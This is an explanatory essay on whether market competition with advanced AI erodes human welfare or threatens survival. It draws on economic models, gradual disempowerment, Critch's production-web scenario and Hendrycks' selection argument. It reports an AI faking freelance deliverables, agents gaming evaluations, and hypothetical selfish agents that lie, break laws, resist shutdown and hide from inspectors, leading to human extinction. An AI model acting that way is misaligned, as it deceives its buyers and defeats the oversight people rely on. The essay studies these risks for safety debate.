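# Does market competition with advanced AI erode human welfare and threaten human survival?

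## What the question means and the ideas it rests on

Market competition is rivalry between sellers for customers, workers and capital. Until recently, people made nearly all the decisions in it, even where machines did the labour. Companies are now handing tasks such as trading, writing software or running a business to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where this will lead. Some expect cheaper goods and more leisure. Others expect competition to make people poorer or push them out of important decisions, and some of these think it could lead to human extinction.

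### Three separate claims

The worry contains three claims. The displacement claim is that AI replaces people in work, decisions or ownership. The welfare claim is that competition involving AI leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be in income, health, security or other aspects of a good life. The safety claim is that rivalry leads AI developers to reduce their safety margins, meaning the testing, safeguards and time they keep in reserve before training, using or releasing a system.

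Each can be true while the other two are false. If AI did all paid work and everyone lived comfortably on dividends or a public income, displacement would be complete, but welfare might well have risen. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by a careers-advice organisation, says that some futures of this kind "could look like a utopia". People in them would still have suffered disempowerment, the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Disempowerment is relative if living standards hold up, as they do here, and absolute if they do not.

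Welfare can fall without anyone losing a job, as when each employee in an office must produce twice as many reports because colleagues with AI tools do. A developer might cut its testing from six months to one and release a product that works and harms nobody, but its safety margin has still shrunk, and the next release may go worse. By contrast, a developer with no rivals and years for testing could sell a perfectly safe system that puts every bookkeeper out of work.

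Competition could threaten human survival in two ways. Thin safety margins could let a dangerous system out. Displacement, if it went far enough, could also leave people with no control over the resources they need to live, even if every AI system did what its owner told it.

### Why economists usually trust competition

The ordinary case for competition starts with price. If a firm sells for $10 something that costs $6 to make, a rival can sell it for $9 and still profit, and a third firm can sell it for $8. Price drifts towards cost (which includes a normal return on the money invested), and customers keep the difference. Competition protects quality in a similar way, so long as customers can judge it, and gives some of the same protection to employees who can leave. These benefits don't depend on managers being kind or even learning anything, because firms that please customers grow whatever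 their owners believe. This is an example of market selection, the process by which some firms, strategies or agents gain a growing share of resources and others lose theirs.

Market discipline may partly restrain AI agents too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents split computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. This diversion is a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it serves want. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms have less use for employees, wages fall, and each additional unit of useful AI work earns more profit. An agent that gives some weight to its firm's profit then has a reason to divert less. This mechanism works only if wages fall, so workers bear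 part of the cost of limiting the diversion.

### Where competition fails people

Competition protects people by pushing firms to improve what customers pay for and can see, but much harm lies outside that. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides to act. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. People downstream are harmed, the factory's customers get cheaper goods, and a cleaner rival loses business.

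Pinter's model has an externality of this sort. Diversion raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output, but each investor in AI capacity takes that chance as given because one firm barely affects it. The loss would reduce profits more than the agent's score on the unauthorised task, so the prospect of it makes useful work less attractive. The economy can therefore settle into either a good state with low diversion or a bad one with high diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers gave a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the values are language models' guesses about a stylised economy.

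Firms can also reduce the consumer spending they all depend on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that laid-off workers buy less. With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $100 per task, giving a task to AI saves the firm $70, before the cost of fitting the AI in. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost wage from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the sector's goods, so the sector loses $35 of sales. If the sector has ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. It therefore keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task costs $66.50, although the ten firms together would earn the most by stopping at $35. This extra automation hurts owners as well as workers. The gap between the two stopping points widens as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist would have no gap.

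The gap remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax many of their assumptions, including that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing in the sector. I have a reservation about what the baseline includes.

It adds up wages and profits but leaves out what buyers gain from getting the same quantity of goods at a lower price.

Customers cannot punish faults they cannot detect. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test on real freelance projects in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings for a 3D modelling job. Only someone who opened the 3D model and inspected its geometry could tell. AI judges tuned on older AI models overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. Where buyers check work this poorly, sellers earn as much from AI that only appears competent as from AI that does the work well.

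People also compete for position, where rank is what counts. If every applicant for a job polishes the application with AI, roughly the same people get hired as before, but every applicant has spent the effort. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models how reliance on AI affects people's own thinking as this kind of contest. People measure themselves against a benchmark that rises with everyone's AI use, so each has a reason to use more, although all would prefer that everyone used less. Better information would not help, because nobody is acting on a mistaken belief.

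### Two firms and one safeguard

Two firms that would both do better by being careful can still end up careless, as an example with invented figures shows. The firms sell the same AI service, and each earns $10 million a year before the cost of safeguards. Their safeguard is a round of testing before every update, which costs each firm $3 million a year. If only one firm drops the testing, it ships faster and takes customers worth $2 million from its rival. Each firm that doesn't test also causes accidents that cost $8 million in an average year: $2 million to itself, $2 million to its rival (because customers lose trust in the whole industry) and $4 million to bystanders.

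| $ million a year | Firm A earns | Firm B earns | Bystanders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A drops it, B keeps it | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| A keeps it, B drops it | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Both drop it | 6 | 6 | 8 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns $10 million by dropping it and $7 million by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns $6 million by dropping it and $3 million by keeping it. Either way, A gains $3 million by dropping it, because it saves $3 million on testing, comes out $2 million ahead on customers, and bears $2 million of the accident costs. B faces the same payoffs. So both drop it and earn $6 million each instead of $7 million, and bystanders lose $8 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both are under competitive pressure, which is the threat of losing customers, capital or position to a rival who does something they would rather not do.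 The result is a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers a standard because rivals might, and all end up worse off.

The argument depends entirely on the accidents being costly. If they cost nothing, the safeguard would be a waste of money, both firms would earn 10 without it, and competition would have usefully eliminated it.

Liability can remove the incentive to drop the safeguard. If courts make each firm pay for the $4 million of harm it does to bystanders, dropping the safeguard loses a firm $1 million whatever its rival does, so both keep it. This works only if courts recover more than $3 million of the $4 million. The expected payment can fall below $3 million where victims cannot prove which system hurt them, or where an accident would do damage worth many times the firm's assets. Customers could have the same effect as courts if they could see which firms test. If $2 million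 of business moved towards the careful firm instead of away from it, dropping the safeguard would again lose a firm $1 million.

Two firms that compete year after year can both keep the safeguard without a court to enforce it. Suppose each firm keeps it as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. A firm that cheats then gains $3 million this year and loses $1 million in every later year. If it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the later losses are worth $9 million and it keeps the safeguard. At 50 cents they are worth $1 million and it cheats. The break-even is 75 cents. Each firm must also be able to see what the other does. If a company expects whichever firm first reaches some level of AI to win everything, it has little reason to care about next year's market.

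Experts disagree about how hard it is for AI developers to escape this trap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do to make the race less intense.

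### Where the worry comes from

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is the best-known statement of the general worry. It discusses fourteen cases, including arms races, polluted fisheries and families who take second jobs to outbid each other for the same houses. In most of them, people are competing for one thing, and some find they can gain an advantage by giving up something else. Those people prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up about where they started, but without the thing they gave up.

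Alexander listed four things that have restrained such contests so far: spare resources, physical limits, coordination through laws and norms, and the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters. He fears that technology weakens these restraints. A coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough that they turn up, but it loses that reason once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. Alexander argues from examples, and the contests in them are harsher than most real ones, where people deal with each other repeatedly and few are wholly selfish.

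Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind, brought the idea into AI policy. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) starts with the fear that developers in a race will cut corners on safety, then argues that intense competition puts any value that reduces performance at risk. Dafoe called this value erosion and suggested that privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly might be at risk today. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that groups that hold back from a useful technology must either adopt it or lose resources to the group that did.

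Two centuries of fierce competition and new machinery have left most people richer and freer, which seems to count against this concern. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) replied that those gains may have come because industrial machines made human labour more productive and because states needed educated, supportive citizens. The earlier shift to farming did not clearly improve people's lives. If AI replaces labour more than it complements it, the labour share (the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital and land) could fall. Firms and governments would then lose one of their reasons for keeping people well. This argument weakens the appeal to history, but it depends heavily on how much human work AI can do.

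By the end of 2026, advanced AI can do a good deal, but unevenly. The Remote Labor Index measures how many of 240 real freelance projects AI agents complete well enough for a reasonable client to accept. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, as 新智元 reported, and newer models have come out since. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI. The model it released in November designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Agents have also begun to buy. *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature, new in November, that lets them help users choose products and complete purchases. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026)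 reports that by August interactive AI agents there were logging six hours for every hour employees worked, human attention had become the bottleneck, and junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee.

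There are four main views of where competition with advanced AI leads. Some people argue that it will remove humans from running the economy step by step, which they call gradual disempowerment. Others expect market selection to favour AI agents that pursue their own interests. Some economists argue instead that trade will keep human work worth paying for even if AI does everything better. Others are less confident about wages and expect people to live on what they own, with aligned AI systems protecting their interests.

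## The view that competition removes people from control of the economy

This view does not depend on AI rebelling. Its holders expect companies, governments and media to hand work and decisions to AI in steps that each look sensible, until people have little say over any of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, called this gradual disempowerment and made the fullest case for it. Their argument has six claims:

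1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
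4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will chase the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by automating can lobby for looser rules on automation.
6. If several systems drift together, people's disempowerment could become permanent, and they might in the end be unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exert explicit influence on purpose, through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. Implicit influence comes from being needed, as the pickers are on Scott Alexander's coffee plantation. For example, a company that wants to dump poison in a river has to find employees willing to do it, and one of them may refuse or call a newspaper. This protection is easy to overlook because no economy has ever run without it. Much explicit influence also depends on people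 being needed, since most people's purchases depend on their wages and a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers.

### Why firms would hand over control

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives to adopt AI. Competitive pressure is the most familiar, and it applies to decisions as well as tasks. A retailer whose managers take a week to approve a price change will lose sales to one whose AI approves it in a second. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, one co-author predicted that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, waiting hours or weeks for people to decide will be "organizational suicide."

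Scalability is another incentive. An accountant takes years to train, but a firm that has one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power. Investors will prefer businesses that can grow this way.

On this view, governance gaps exist where the law burdens human work more than AI work. Suppose an employee earns $50,000 and costs another $8,000 in payroll taxes and insurance, while an AI system that does the same job costs $55,000. The firm saves $3,000 by automating, even though the AI costs more than the person's wage.

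Anticipatory disinvestment happens when people stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless. If students avoid radiography because they think AI will replace radiographers, hospitals run short of radiographers and buy the AI sooner.

Even a monopolist would have reasons to replace people with AI, since it could copy AI workers and would owe less payroll tax. Weaker competition would therefore slow the transfer of economic control from people to AI, but not stop it.

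People might lose influence well before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people working alone will first have to compete with people working in teams with AI assistants. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, those values will have less influence even if people still hold every job.

### How spending power moves

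Household spending equals a little over two-thirds of US GDP, and pay makes up between half and two-thirds of national income, depending on the measure. Firms therefore earn most of their revenue from households, which get most of their income from work.

An example with invented figures shows what could happen as the labour share falls. In this economy, wage earners own nothing and owners do no paid work. Everyone spends all their income, a fifth of it on land for homes, farms or data centres. The amount of land is fixed.

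| | Total income | Labour share | Wage earners spend | Owners spend | Land that wage earners can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 billion | 60% | $60 billion | $40 billion | 60% |
| After some automation | $200 billion | 30% | $60 billion | $140 billion | 30% |
| After much more | $500 billion | 10% | $50 billion | $450 billion | 10% |

In the second row, wage earners have as much money as before, and many goods have probably become cheaper. But wage earners now account for 30 cents of each dollar spent, down from 60, so firms have more reason to design products for the owners. If cheaper goods make up for more expensive land, wage earners live as well as before but have less influence over what firms make, which is relative disempowerment.

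By the third row, wage earners can afford a sixth of the land they started with. They are no worse fed or housed if farmers and builders now get six times as much out of each acre. Otherwise, their disempowerment has become absolute, even though the country is five times as rich. This can happen without anyone wishing them harm, because markets supply what people need only while people can outbid other users of the land, energy and materials that go into it. For example, a farmer sells wheat for bread as long as it pays better than leasing the field for solar panels, which it may not do once data centres bid up the price of power.

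People disagree about how close this could come to starvation. One critic on LessWrong estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world GDP, which a much richer world could cover with a very small tax. Another participant replied that food alone is a low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's GDP. An economy ten times the size could still afford that, if whoever controlled it chose to pay.

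People's share falls in several formal models. Restrepo (2025) models artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computers that can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, the labour share converges to zero, though wages do not. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a breakthrough in AI makes total consumption jump and the typical household's share of it drop. If the total doubles, a household gets richer as long as its share falls by less than half. But the size of the drop is an input to the model, so the model cannot be used to predict whether disempowerment will be relative or absolute.

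*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI systems that keep their own earnings. People and AI both accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero even if the AI respects human property, though inequality among people might stay fairly limited. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has the bleakest result, but also the least informative. The paper defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income and assumes that wages decline exponentially as AI does more of the work. Human power then collapses almost by definition, and someone living very well on dividends would count as having none.

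In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay from February 2026, Kulveit argues that economists who model the economy after AGI change a few parameters but leave the structure of society as it was, so their models are irrelevant or misleading. Some of this criticism is fair, since a model that assumes secure property rights cannot show whether they would last. But the criticism applies equally to models whose conclusions support Kulveit's view.

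In the example above, the owners are people, so spending power has moved from wage earners to other humans. That is bad for the wage earners, but humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners lost it too.

### The production web

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how competition might remove people from control of the economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His story begins with competing companies selling software that advises managers. The software turns out to be good enough to run staff directly, so managers let it. Companies that keep human managers fall behind.

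In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies can deal with each other much faster than with anyone else. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading among themselves and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from outside. One member adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their employees, who leave with generous retirement packages.

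Customers do well at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies' AI systems pursue objectives that formed in training during the early boom, and nobody can interpret them. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a record of payments. Board members worry that they can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. The courts don't help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

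By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' sites are well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

Critch then varied the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, programmers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or become irrelevant. In a much faster version, trading programs begin to cover the Earth with factories in their second year.

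Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, one who stops to look in a shop window soon catches up, and the group arrives no matter who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to keep one friend away from the restaurant.

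Competitive pressure similarly sustains the production web. A company that refuses to automate loses business to others that do, and automation continues without it. Critch concluded that making particular AI systems safe, or shutting down a particular company, might not be enough, and that people might also have to reduce the pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate more. Critch does not think all such processes are bad, and supports a proposal to have private firms compete at regulating AI.

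A later reviewer, who admired the essay, pointed out that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes punish companies for automating. Critch also doesn't explain why shareholders, who still own these companies on paper, would stop receiving the profits or lose the power to replace the management.

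Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, fill this gap with a change in the law. In their scenario, people befriend robots and campaign for their rights, and by 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. Some countries ban owning sufficiently intelligent machines. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of both customers and voters. Landowners then earn more from solar panels than from crops, and most people starve.

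This explains how the owners lose out, but the decisive step is a political choice to give machines rights and property, and competition doesn't force that choice. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, makes the related point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an owner who lets AI earn money for them with no supervision can compete as hard as one who gives the AI its own money.

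### Whether people would notice and stop it

Davidson also expects people to respond. A sudden AI takeover might leave them no time to do so, but gradual disempowerment would happen in public, and people could study it and use AI to help fix it. If everyone were on course to lose everything, they would all have a strong reason to act. Davidson adds that only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they will deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

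Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it. Their scenario includes hardly any social conflict, yet new technology has often provoked revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that the skilled professionals who now feel threatened may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Countries may also diverge, and the European Union's stronger protection for workers could reduce the harm there.

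These cases show that people resist, but they give less reason to think that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The writers did win limits on AI, but the studios could not make new shows without writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this implicit influence. If they are right, resistance will work best early on, when fewer people see a need for it.

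*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies that AI runs and people own, concedes that AI may come to control much of the economy and suggests politics as part of the remedy. People can vote whether or not they have a job. But Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because they expect governments to give less attention to workers they no longer need.

It also matters whether people could still reverse the process once they noticed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. A country that had automated its power stations but still had engineers who could run them would not meet that definition.

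The authors replied to Davidson in the comments on the critique. One of them doubted that leaders would cooperate even if they saw the danger. A leader might gladly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for leaving everything to an AI afterwards, and each leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on the rest. Leaders who do want to cooperate still have to agree on how to split the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so. On LessWrong, another author said that the main question was how much people would have to give up to escape a race to the bottom. If the answer is very little, "we might be fine". None of them has estimated this, so it is hard to say whether Davidson or the authors are too confident.

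### Whether the story needs misaligned AI

The AI systems in Critch's story have objectives that nobody chose, so they are misaligned. Critics suspect the whole argument depends on this misalignment. Davidson thinks every convincing version of gradual disempowerment either involves misaligned AI or ends with a small group of people holding most of the power. Owners with honest and loyal AI advisers could ask whether they were heading for ruin and change course if so. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

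The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite position in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to hand over more and more power even if every AI system does what its user and developer want, and thinks people would probably not survive long afterwards.

When a commenter raised the alignment objection on LessWrong, one of the authors called the objection obvious and admitted that the paper had not directly addressed it. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had made a similar objection to Critch's story. The authors have since given two main replies.

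In one reply, Kulveit expects the AI systems in a ministry or large company to be aligned with the institution rather than with the people nominally in charge of it. Similarly, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or where it goes. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, so a violent AI takeover might be a better comparison. This is a good objection, although British monarchs did give up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what had happened to these kings.

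The other reply is that people might know how to build aligned AI and still not use it, because a rival's less careful system works better. One author imagined two groups with powerful AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. The author predicted that group A would survive, but its humans would no longer be in power.

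A critic answered that this depends on whether staying in charge takes resources once or every year. In an invented example, both groups start with equal resources. If staying in charge takes a fifth of group B's resources once, and B then grows as fast as group A, B keeps 44% of the total for ever. If it instead slows B's growth, so that B's resources grow by 80% a year while A's double, B has 11% of the total after 20 years and about 0.5% after 50.

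The critic expected the cost to be mostly a one-off, while the author thought that people would keep facing trade-offs between safety and performance. Davidson gives a reason to side with the critic, which is that long before 50 years had passed, people could set millions of AI researchers to work on making alignment better and cheaper. But those researchers would have to be aligned well enough to do the job honestly, and group B would have to wait for their results while group A kept growing.

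## The view that selection favours self-interested AI agents

Group A outgrows group B because group A's AI pursues only power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition across the whole economy will similarly spread AI agents that serve their own interests, even if many developers try to build helpful ones.

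### Hendrycks's argument

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, whose developers copied each other's best features while Internet Explorer lost its users and died out.

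According to Hendrycks, AI agents meet all three conditions. They differ because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. New agents resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, imitate competitors, and reuse data and training methods even when they train a model from scratch. Some agents are more successful than others because customers keep some and drop others.

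The next premise is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads copies of the agent, or of similar agents, at the expense of others, even if it doesn't intend this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs doesn't understand genetics, but it leaves more offspring than one that cares for all cubs equally.

Selfish agents would have several advantages. An agent that is willing to break the law when it is unlikely to be caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also profit from illegal acts. An agent that exaggerates its results may keep a contract it would otherwise lose. If switching off an agent would also stop the payroll, its owner will hesitate to do it, so the agent will outlast others that are easier to replace.

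Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later paper that restates the argument, applies the definition to AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Hendrycks also applies it to AI that takes over a task and leaves people without work. By this standard, an obedient bookkeeping program is selfish if it replaces a bookkeeper. Selection for selfishness in this sense is just displacement, and it gives little reason to expect agents that lie or resist being switched off.

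Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would also make AI agents cooperate with people. Reciprocity works when each side can return a favour, but very capable AI might gain as little from people as people gain from ravens. Animals help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to AI. Groups that cooperate can defeat groups that don't, but a group of AI agents would include people only if people made it stronger. All three mechanisms could make AI agents cooperate with each other and leave people out.

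Moral reasoning might also lead AI to behave well, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI acts on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

### How quickly a trait could spread

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the make-up of a population. In its step-by-step form, it is:

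new share = old share × (copies left by each agent of this type ÷ copies left by the average agent)

A type of agent that leaves more copies than average becomes a larger share of the population. Suppose 1% of agents have some trait, and each of them leaves 1% more copies per generation than an agent without it. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The trait reaches half the population once that ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01, or about 462 generations. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 48.

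| Advantage per generation | Generations to go from 1% to half | If a generation lasts three months | If a generation lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 115 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 48 | 12 years | 11 months |

The length of a generation therefore matters as much as the size of the advantage. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, with agents eventually modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a modification counts as a generation here only if selection has had time to act on it. If a company needs three months to find out which of two agents earns more, faster self-modification won't speed up that comparison.

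The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same, that copies keep the trait, that the population is large enough for luck to even out, and that nobody intervenes. Inspectors who removed one in eleven agents with the trait each generation would exactly cancel a 10% advantage, and removing more would make the trait rarer.

The equation doesn't specify which traits have the advantage. It applies equally to honesty, a pleasant manner and deceit, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think that selfish agents will leave more copies.

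### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, because they vary, they inherit their parents' traits, and some have more puppies than others. Yet people have made most breeds friendly and obedient by refusing to breed from dogs that bite.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, change comes in small steps, and nothing guides the outcome. AI companies, by contrast, take ideas from many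 competitors at once, make large changes, and try to foresee the results.

Boudry and Friederich consider human guidance the most important difference. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 reproduced more successfully than other models.

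Domestication does not guarantee safety. Some people breed dogs to fight, and armies may want AI that is good at killing. Domestication can also be incomplete. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) points out that dogs still bite after thousands of years of breeding and that cattle still struggle when someone tries to kill them. Boudry hopes that domestication can be more complete in AI, since AI need not start with a wild animal's instinct to survive.

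Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection and replied that people often have little real control even when they make the choice, because competitive pressure can determine it. A manager may prefer an agent that never breaks the law, but buy one that might because a competitor has it and this quarter's results look poor.

Boudry and Friederich respond that other dangerous technologies have become safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation.

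They admit that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas general-purpose AI has countless uses and its engineers cannot fully explain how it works. They don't think this prevents people from selecting for useful traits, since farmers bred useful crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

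The comparison with airlines supports Boudry and Friederich's argument only where failures are easy to see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a client could easily have missed GPT-5.5's faked renderings. Buyers who miss such fakes will select AI systems for how good their work looks.

### Agents that hide what they are

An AI agent that understands how people choose between agents could behave well only while they are watching. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Tests meant to select for clean cars therefore selected for cars that could pass them. Similarly, inspectors who remove every agent they catch cheating may leave behind those best at avoiding detection.

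Boudry and Friederich call this reasoning close to circular. An agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce selfishness, agents would have to gradually become more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

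But Hendrycks's argument doesn't require selection to create the first selfish agent. Training might produce a few by accident, and selection would then only have to spread them. Whether they spread depends on how often people catch them, how large their advantage is, and whether they get better at hiding faster than detection improves. Some researchers have started to test parts of this by tuning language models to win simulated markets.

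Developers could also try to stop new variants from appearing. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that AI systems could preserve their goals by copying themselves with error correction, and that people might reset a system whose goals had drifted. Animal breeders can do neither. However, exact copying would not be enough for agents that keep learning after release or combine with other agents in untested ways.

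### What buyers want

In his blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, though biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen asked for a model with two features.

One objection is that people choose AI that pleases them, at least at first. They preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor because it was more useful. Some buyers might want a ruthless agent, perhaps for trading, but Cowen doubts that most would, since few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant.

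The other feature is a contract that gives an agent a reason to do what its employer wants. A shop owner who can't watch the manager all day could rent the shop to the manager for a fixed sum and let the manager keep the profit. A manager who doesn't mind risk will then work exactly as hard as the business justifies, but one who dislikes risk will need a safer contract and will work less hard. Cowen thinks similar contracts might work with AI for a while, and that people would stop investing in agents that did no work.

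Cowen is right that the paper needs a model, because verbal arguments alone can't establish whether the advantages of selfishness outweigh the penalties. The point about contracts is weaker, because a contract can motivate an AI agent only if the employer can withhold something the agent wants and the agent can't get it more easily by taking it.

An AI agent can please its buyers without serving their interests. Hendrycks points out that people who train AI reward it for saying what they believe to be true, so a system may learn to flatter them or leave out inconvenient facts. An agent can also please its buyer by harming third parties, for example by finding a landlord legal ways to keep tenants' deposits.

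### When AI agents choose other AI agents

Cowen limits both points to the early days of AI, and Boudry and Friederich's argument also assumes that people make the choices. But agents already help customers pick products. A company could let one agent hire others to write its software or handle its advertising, and replace any that perform badly. Hendrycks expects companies to delegate such decisions as they get used to AI, and AI to eventually design its own successors.

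A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the spread of self-interest could depend on who chooses which agents to copy. Suppose that when AI chooses, it looks only at results, and self-interested agents leave 10% more copies than others. When people choose, they also check how an agent got its results, and self-interested agents leave 10% fewer copies. The trait then dies out if people make more than half of the choices and spreads if they make less than half. If they make only a fifth, self-interested agents leave 6% more copies overall and grow from 1% of agents to half in about 79 generations.

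The outcome would differ if the choosing agent checked conduct as well as results. An aligned agent could do that more thoroughly than a person, because it could read every log without losing focus. Delegation would then strengthen domestication. But checking takes time and money, so a company under competitive pressure may tell its agent to skip it. A self-interested choosing agent might also favour agents that will favour it in return.

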